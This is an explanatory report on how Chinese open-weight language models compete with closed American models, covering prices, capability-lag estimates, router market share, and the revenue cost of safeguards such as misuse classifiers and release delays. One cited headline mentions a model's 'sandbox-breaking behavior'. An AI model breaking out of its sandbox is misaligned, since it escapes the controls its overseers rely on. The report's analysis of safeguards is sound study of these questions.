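# Chinese Open-Weight Models, Closed AI Providers and the Commercial Cost of Safeguards

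## The two kinds of model and the argument about safeguards

Some developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the model as a file for anyone to download. The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to their best models, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish many of theirs. The two groups now compete for many of the same customers. Price is the obvious reason to move from an American model to a Chinese one, but some people in the industry also argue that the restrictions American companies place on their strongest models to prevent misuse get in the way of legitimate work.

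The downloadable file holds the model's weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone is free to download, use and modify its weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reserves a stricter label, "fully open-source", for models whose developers also release the code and the training data. Most of the models it discusses are open-weight only.

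A closed model is one whose owner keeps the weights private. Customers reach it through the owner's app, through a cloud company that resells it under licence, or through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The owner can alter, restrict or withdraw the model at any time. Once weights are published, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out.

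Not everyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The weights of GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, take up 1.51 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and no ordinary laptop can hold that much. A business without suitable servers can rent the model from a hosting company through an API, much as it would rent a closed one, but many hosts can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price.

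### The main releases, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits use, modification and resale. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute R1's appeal to its being free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many uses, rather than the best model for every purpose. Other Chinese developers published strong models over the following months. In June 2025 even the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for proprietary models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family.

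In the United States, Meta had championed open models but stepped back. OpenAI sells the closed GPT series, Google sells Gemini, and Anthropic sells Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic's most capable general model was in its Opus line. In April the company added a stronger class, Mythos, and gave the first version only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. In June it launched the next version under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. It also gave vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

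Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using either model. Anthropic could not easily screen its users, so it took both offline for everyone and later restored them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* in the newsletter The Batch. Z.ai gave subscribers access to the model on 13 June and released the weights to the public on 16 June under the MIT licence. OpenAI soon agreed to let the government approve each customer for its new model, GPT-5.6.

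Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and published the weights on the 27th. It released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API in late October and made it downloadable on 4 November. By then the model's closed rivals were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and released Fable 5.2 in November.

### How each kind earns money

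Both kinds of provider bill API customers by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. They charge a higher rate for the tokens the model writes (output) than for those the customer sends (input). The table below shows the bill for a hypothetical customer that sends a billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens a month. Willison recorded the June 2026 prices of GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The autumn prices of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 come from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

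| Model | Kind | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $1.40 / $4.40 | $2,280 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | $2 / $10 | $4,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5 / $25 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | $5 / $30 | $11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $8 / $40 | $16,000 |

Comparing prices per token can be misleading because models rarely need the same number of tokens for the same work. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per task. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task, against 24,000 for MiniMax-M3, another Chinese open-weight model.

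Closed providers depend on API fees and subscriptions. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and it has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on.

Open-weight developers also sell API access and subscriptions, but releasing the weights lets competitors sell access to the same models. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 in June, almost all at the same price, and the MIT licence obliges none of them to pay Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence is more restrictive. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that a business selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in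 August, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

Publishing weights also brings indirect returns. It earns a laboratory credibility among researchers abroad, and a company such as Alibaba, which also rents out computing power, can hope that developers who build on its models will become cloud customers. Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether these strategies are viable in the long term. When a customer switches from Anthropic to GLM-5.2, the money may go to an American hosting company and never reach China.

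Much of the evidence about who uses which models comes from routers, services such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway that pass customers' requests to many models. Customers can often switch models by changing a line of settings. Router data cover only the traffic that passes through these services, and a model's share of tokens can differ widely from its share of spending.

### What counts as a safeguard

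A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model. A developer can build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can check each request automatically, monitor accounts, store conversations for later inspection, verify users' identities, and release the model only to chosen customers.

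Publishing a model's files removes all the safeguards in that second group. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model solved 81% of the problems in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without that precaution. But once the files are published, Moonshot cannot reliably see how people use them, and users can retrain the model as they like.

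Fable 5 is the fullest example of the server-side kind. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback and considers it a far better experience than a refusal. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they were concentrated in biology and chemistry. Anthropic chose to send most requests in those fields to the weaker model, harmless or not, because it preferred to release Fable early with overly broad safeguards rather than later with precise ones. A legitimate request that a safeguard treats as misuse is called a false positive.

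With the launch, Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. This included business customers' traffic, although some of them had contracts for zero data retention, under which a provider stores nothing after it has answered. Anthropic planned a trusted access programme as well, to give vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers. Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research tasks.

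### The commercial gap

The commercial gap is the net revenue that a provider loses because of a safeguard. To find it, one would compare the provider's actual revenue with what it would have earned from the same model, at the same price and with the same availability, had it left the safeguard out. Written as a sum:

commercial gap = L − B

Here L is the revenue lost when customers leave, buy less or never sign up because of the safeguard, and B is the revenue gained when customers buy, or buy more, because of it. Suppose a safeguard drives away $5 million of business a year and reassures a bank that then spends $2 million. The commercial gap is $3 million. If the bank had spent $6 million, the gap would be minus $1 million, meaning the safeguard brought in more revenue than it lost. The definition leaves out the expense of running the safeguard and the harm it prevents, both of which affect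 whether a safeguard is worth having.

Customers also leave for reasons that have nothing to do with L, and their departures look much the same from outside.

The customer in the table could cut a $10,000 bill to $2,280 by switching from Claude Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 for similar work. If this price gap is the motive, the customer would leave even if Anthropic removed all its safeguards.

A capability gap is a difference in how well two models do the work. A finance company that uses GPT-6 Astra to read company accounts might find that Kimi K3.1 Pro makes fewer mistakes. On OfficeQA Pro v2, a test of financial document analysis, Moonshot reported 64.4% for its own model and 54.4% for Astra. The finance company might switch even if the two models cost the same.

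An access gap arises when a customer cannot get a model or cannot count on keeping it. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music startup Stems Labs, had come to depend on Fable 5 before it went offline in June. He told Dawn that the episode was a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Z.ai was advertising to people in that position with a promise of "no regional limits" on *GLM 5.2 FP8*, its page for one version of the GLM 5.2 model.

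A genetics company might have access to Fable 5, be able to afford it and think it the best model for the job, but find that Opus 4.8 answers most of its questions. If the company leaves Anthropic for that reason, its spending belongs in L. If it moves to a cheaper Claude model instead, Anthropic loses only the difference between the two bills.

A safeguard can produce what looks like a capability gap. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as writing software exploits, while Fable 5, which is the same model with classifiers added, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. A security company that compared Fable 5 with an open-weight rival and chose the rival might blame a weak model when the classifiers were the cause. If Anthropic withholds Mythos 5 from a customer as a precaution, the lost sale is also a cost of the safeguard. But access can be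 limited for other reasons, such as the government's order in June or Anthropic's plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions later that month because it lacked computing capacity.

Customers can also have several reasons for leaving. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi listed Fable's data retention among the likely reasons, along with dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue figures alone cannot separate these causes. The useful test is whether a customer would have stayed if only the safeguard had been different.

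### The argument in six premises

The claim that safeguards send business to Chinese open-weight models rests on six premises. Each can fail separately, with different consequences.

1. **Open-weight models are close enough to substitute for closed ones.** Z.ai, in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, put its model at 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the research institute Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months. "Close enough" depends on the task, so the premise may hold for some customers and not for others. Where it fails, a customer who resents a safeguard has no downloadable model worth moving to, and must tolerate the safeguard or try another closed provider.

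2. **Open-weight models cost less.** This premise helps the argument and also muddies it. A low price makes leaving easier for a customer whom safeguards annoy, but it gives every other customer a reason to leave too. If open-weight models cost as much as closed ones, fewer customers would move, and those who did would be better evidence that something other than price was at work.

3. **Customers can switch, and do.** Many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) makes the opposite case: companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that swapping the model would not dislodge it. If switching is that hard, irritation with safeguards would show up in complaints long before it showed up in revenue, and mostly through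 new customers who chose something else from the start.

4. **Safeguards lower the value of closed models to some paying customers.** Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Without this premise the movement of customers could be entirely real and safeguards would have no part in it. Loosening them would win nobody back.

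5. **Those customers are worth enough to matter.** The number of annoyed users settles little here, because spending is so uneven. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and two customers alone supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. If the people whom safeguards obstruct spend little, L is above zero but too small to influence what a provider does.

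6. **They go to open-weight models, and not to another closed one.** A customer who is tired of Fable's classifiers can try GPT or Gemini, or stay with Anthropic and use Claude Opus 5, which hands flagged security requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 did, as The Batch reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A move to OpenAI or Google still costs Anthropic money, so a commercial gap can exist without this premise. But the beneficiary is then an American competitor, and closed providers could shrink the loss by adopting similar safeguards, a remedy that does nothing about a model anyone can download.

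Someone who thinks price explains nearly everything can accept premises 1 to 3 and dispute premise 4 or 5. Someone who thinks safeguards attract business can accept all six, because together they show only that L is above zero and that the money goes to open-weight models. None of the premises concerns B, the revenue that safeguards bring in.

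## How far behind open-weight models are, and what a safety delay costs

Premise 1 is that open-weight models can substitute for closed ones. Whether they can depends first on how far behind they are. Researchers measure this as capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates range from about two months to ten. Much of the variation comes from differences in the tests used and in the rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

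### Computing the lag

The calculation starts from an index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. Suppose the best open-weight model available on day t has the score S. The researcher looks up the first day on which a closed model open to the public scored S or more, and subtracts:

capability lag on day t = t − (first day a closed model scored at least S)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag that day was 64 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by one day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. EconoTimes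 (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* that Kimi caught up "within 93 days", but 29 of those days passed after Kimi's release.

The best score among closed models jumps with each major release, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in time. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 in June, so on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

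Moonshot has been catching up by this measure. Its previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when the weights came out on 27 July, matching a closed model's score from 23 April. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later and matched a score from 1 September, so Moonshot covered 131 days of closed-model progress in 100 days. Two releases are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the longer record is uneven. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 368, five days after Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights.

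### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI got its general estimate of four months by repeating the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaging the results. It used its own index and a more lenient rule, under which an open-weight model had caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of samples. Epoch produced these samples by recalculating the index scores many times from resampled test results, because every score has a margin of error. It then measured the lag from the last day on which the leading closed model was not clearly better.

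The two rules can give very different lags. Suppose a closed model leads the field from 1 March to 1 July, and an open-weight model with a slightly lower score comes out on 1 August. Raschka's rule measures the lag from March, which gives five months, while Epoch's measures it from July, which gives one. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, its average lag rose from four months to six.

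The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measured cybersecurity separately in October 2026 and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning about half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind. That range mostly reflects the length of the task. The Decoder gives a lag of four to five months for short exercises and about seven for long ones with many steps.

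Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 look much better than Epoch's. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came in behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Developers choose which results to publish, and Fable 5's classifiers may have lowered its score on security work, so the CyberGym result does not show that GLM-5.3 matches Fable 5's underlying model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

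The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or not, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more. It therefore warns that four months may be too low an estimate.

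Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Epoch's average for general capabilities rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In September 2026, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of task that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy.

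When models improve faster, the capability gap can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the model fewer months behind than its predecessors, but added that "the months are denser now". The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At twice the pace, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

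### What the scores miss

A business that gives a model a long job cares about how often the whole job comes out right, and small differences in accuracy per step compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without an error in about 37% of attempts, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. The task-length data behind Mozilla's estimate only partly address this, because METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, and few businesses would accept a 50% success rate.

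Early users' assessments of Kimi K3 differed from its benchmark results. Raschka's index put it 95 days behind, while thezvi estimated at least four months and most likely six. thezvi based this longer estimate on two observations: Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, using many more tokens than Fable or Sol typically use in similar tests, and the model was excellent at some things and weaker at others. Few people had tried it by then, and thezvi allowed for a wide margin of error.

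Old tests can also understate how far open models are behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rescaled four tests from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 so that the best result on each was 100. Llama-2-70B averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5. But by then closed developers had released models that reason at length before they answer, and a month later even DeepSeek's stronger R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's scale.

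Most comparisons assume that someone else runs the open-weight model on very large machines. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own single server would therefore be using a model more than four months behind.

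The largest omission is unreleased models. Raschka and Epoch count only models that closed developers have released or that have enough public results. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly have unreleased models well ahead of anything at Z.ai or Moonshot. He argues that American companies spend months testing a model before release, and that Chinese laboratories use those months to keep improving theirs. He thinks this is probably the main reason the Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier.

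The lag between public releases is the right measure for revenue, because customers can buy only what is on sale. But part of the measured closeness comes from safety work that delays releases. If Anthropic finishes a model in February and safety work delays its sale until June, the measured lag of every open-weight model that later matches it is four months shorter than if Anthropic had released it immediately.

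### When close is close enough

Premise 1 requires only that open-weight models be good enough for the work in question, not that they match closed ones, and the threshold differs by task. Suppose sorting customer emails requires a score of 250 on the Progress Index, and checking a large company's accounts requires 350. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, so it could sort the emails but not check the accounts. The lag makes no commercial difference for the emails, because both kinds of model passed 250 long ago and the customer wouldn't notice any improvement from a better closed model. But a customer who wants the accounts checked has to buy from a closed provider until an open-weight model reaches 350.

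The evidence on ordinary programming favours the premise. In an independent run of the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, reported by Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 scored almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 and roughly four points below Opus 4.8, much the same gap as Z.ai itself had reported. Mozilla concluded that open-weight models remain behind in reasoning and complex autonomous work, but that many people now consider them "good enough" for many tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to gain most in repetitive automation. He also sees room for closed laboratories to pull ahead where they can train a model directly on user feedback. A developer whose model runs on other companies' servers collects much less of that feedback.

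Premise 1 therefore holds for much routine work and some programming, but it is weakest for long tasks and cybersecurity. This is a problem for the wider argument because cybersecurity is one of the fields where safeguards interfere most. A security company that leaves Fable because of its classifiers gives up more capability than a company that writes ordinary business software would by leaving.

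### The lead as a source of revenue

While a closed provider is ahead, it sells capabilities that no downloadable model offers. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before its stock market listing. On its face, this suggests that a provider that falls a few months behind could lose most of its revenue.

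The 80% figure probably overstates the danger. Customers tend to adopt a provider's newest model routinely, and Anthropic released two new versions of Fable between September and November. A company with no competitors would report a similar share if it updated its product that often. Six months is also longer than most general estimates of the lag, so some of the 80% may have come from models that an open-weight rival had already matched. If so, those customers stayed for other reasons or had not yet moved. Estimating the value of the lead would require knowing how much revenue a provider loses when a new model is late, which the 80% figure does not separate out.

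The same prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence that such a loss has occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In October he had written on X that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Nobody outside the company can check how long that lead was, and Amodei has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices.

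### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it particular skills and behaviour. Anthropic wanted the time to strengthen its security and improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if the company was not satisfied by January.

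Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. How much of the lead six weeks represents depends on the estimate used, from about a quarter of a six-month lead to about an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

| Estimate of the lead over open-weight or Chinese models | Lead in days | Share that six weeks would use up |
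|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 | 66% |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 | 45% |
| Epoch AI, general average | about 120 | 35% |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | about 180 to 210 | 20% to 23% |
| Amodei, upper end of his range | 365 | 12% |

A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a lead of about three months. This assumes that rivals do not slow down and that nothing else changes, and either assumption could be wrong.

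Starting pretraining later need not delay a product by the same amount. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic could likewise keep improving the models it has already pretrained while it delays the new run. Chinese developers have also had delays. According to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights to complete safety work, so customers who wanted to download the model had to wait too.

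The lag is also measured from the best closed model of any company. If Anthropic releases a model late and OpenAI or Google does not, open-weight models remain just as far behind the closed frontier. Anthropic would lose ground mainly to its American competitors, because customers who want the strongest model would go to one of them. The delay would send business to Moonshot or Z.ai only if a customer preferred Claude to the other closed models, but not strongly enough to wait for the next Claude model.

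Some of the six-week delay may also protect the lead, since a competitor who stole the weights could catch up in less than three months. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to harden Anthropic's defences against the theft of its weights.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin, and the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares at that day's close.

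### Why two to three days is also a fair estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a much smaller estimate for the same decision. Its model implies that postponing the run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

Forty-two days and three days can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose the new model's release moves from 1 May to 12 June. For those six weeks Anthropic can sell only its older models, and a rival that launches on 15 May competes against them. The lost sales depend on the release date of that one product.

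How soon AI develops dangerous capabilities depends on how quickly research accumulates over a period much longer than six weeks. While the pretraining run is delayed, Anthropic's researchers keep testing ideas with smaller experiments and existing models, and most of what they learn will go into later models on roughly the original schedule. The six-week delay will therefore postpone dangerous capabilities by only a small fraction of that time.

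Lifland's group attaches more weight to another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. Using its own model of AI progress, the group estimates that keeping to this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. It also costs Anthropic little in sales, at least directly, because the company can release the product and continue the exempted work in the meantime.

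A safety measure can therefore cost the company a lot of money while delaying dangerous capabilities very little, or cost it little while delaying them a lot. The estimate of two or three days also leaves out part of the pretraining delay's benefit. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve the security and alignment of one model, and a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive doesn't measure how well the company has prepared for them.

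### The pause on releases

Alongside the delay, Anthropic put a hold on the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. The hold gives up revenue more directly than the delay does, because a finished model could go on sale immediately, while one that has not begun pretraining is many months from earning anything. Each week of the hold adds to L, the lost revenue term in the commercial gap, to the extent that customers would otherwise have bought more or stayed longer.

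The immediate loss may be modest, because Fable 5.2 is still on sale and leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points on the Progress Index. The risk grows with the length of the hold. Moonshot published one set of weights 100 days after the previous one. If its next model matches Fable 5.2 while Anthropic is still holding back stronger models until it has better classifiers, Anthropic will have no lead over Moonshot in the market. If the improved classifiers block fewer legitimate requests, customers would also benefit, and Anthropic could recover part of the loss later.

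### Do Chinese laboratories keep pace by copying?

How much a delay costs depends partly on how the followers keep up. American developers complain that Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training their models on answers from American ones. A laboratory that does this gains some of the stronger model's skill without working out how its competitor produced it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it mostly has to wait until that model is released.

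thezvi considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, and thinks that much of it probably came from Fable. It is also "nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and size accounts for many of its gains. Its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly where the trend of earlier Chinese models would have put it, which leaves little for a sudden burst of copying to explain.

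The dates support the same conclusion. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and soon went offline for a time, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect answers from Fable, enough to influence post-training but hardly the pretraining of a model that large. In thezvi's judgment, Kimi K3's post-training is closer to the frontier than its pretraining. One would expect this equally from a laboratory that copies answers and from one that puts most of its own effort into post-training, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.3.

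NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that other observers see Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese developers no longer simply copy American systems. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had since joined OpenAI, called it a genuinely capable model, and he had no obvious reason to flatter his employer's competitor. Lambert's explanation, that Chinese laboratories keep working while American ones test, also does not depend on copying.

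If Moonshot's progress depended mostly on copying Claude, a late release from Anthropic would delay Moonshot too, and the lead would shrink by much less than six weeks. The classifiers that block distillation would then protect Anthropic's revenue as well as limit misuse. If Lambert is right, the followers keep catching up during every week that an American company delays a release for safety. The timing and the trend of Kimi K3 fit his account better, though Fable's answers would still have been useful to Moonshot in the last weeks before launch.

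## Market share counted in tokens, money and customers

Premise 3 is that customers can switch to open-weight models, and do. Market share can be measured in tokens, money or customers, and the evidence for this premise looks strongest when it is measured in tokens. Open-weight models processed more than 70% of the tokens that passed through Vercel's router in September 2026, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), up from 7% the previous December, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. But they accounted for only about 23% of September's spending on the router, and payment records show that few American companies use the services that sell such models.

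### Four kinds of share

A model's share of tokens is the number of tokens it processes divided by the number all models process. Its share of spending is the money spent on it divided by the money spent on all models. A provider's share of paying firms is the percentage of firms that pay it any amount. Since a firm can pay several providers, these percentages can add up to more than 100%. A developer's share of downloads is the number of times its models are downloaded divided by the number of all model downloads from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models.

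Suppose a market has five customers. One is a retailer that sorts shoppers' messages with an open-weight model rented from a hosting company. It uses 900 million tokens a month at $0.50 per million and pays $450. The other four are law firms that each use 25 million tokens a month of a closed model at $10 per million and together pay $1,000. The open-weight model then has 90% of the tokens, 31% of the spending and 20% of the customers.

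If the retailer downloads the model and runs it on its own servers, it stops paying the hosting company. The open-weight share then falls to zero in any count based on routers or bills, although the model does the same work as before. Open-weight models make up 100% of downloads, and would still do so with a thousand law firms, because nobody can download a closed model.

Download counts can therefore compare open-weight developers only with one another, and only roughly. A hosting company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, while an automated system may download the same file every time it starts. A rise in downloads of Alibaba's models could mean that Meta has lost market share or that more people are experimenting, but it cannot show that Anthropic has lost a sale.

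Token shares show where most of the work goes, but they don't measure revenue. Of the four measures, spending is the closest to L, the revenue a provider loses because of a safeguard, though it also reflects losses from every other cause. Counting firms shows how widely a provider's customers are spread, but it treats a company that spends $20 a month the same as one that spends $2 million.

### Token shares on the two routers

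On OpenRouter, which has the longer record, closed models such as GPT-5 kept about 70% of tokens in 2025 and open models had about 30%. Chinese open models had 1.2% in late 2024, averaged 13% of weekly tokens over 2025 and peaked at nearly 30%. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) presented that peak as a share of global usage, although it was measured only on OpenRouter.

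*The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens by late September 2026. Peter Walker is OpenRouter's head of insights, so he has the data and a reason to recommend using many models. Chinese models processed about two thirds of the open-weight tokens, or roughly 40% of all OpenRouter traffic, three times their average share for 2025. American hosts served 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models.

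Vercel's figures cover a different population, teams of developers who connect their finished applications to AI models through its AI Gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), the first of its monthly reports, covered more than 200,000 teams over the seven months to April 2026. In later editions, the open-weight share of tokens was 29% in June, 36% in July and 56% in August.

DeepSeek accounts for much of this rise. Its share of the gateway's tokens grew from less than 1% in April to about a quarter in July. Its cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens that month, more than any other model.

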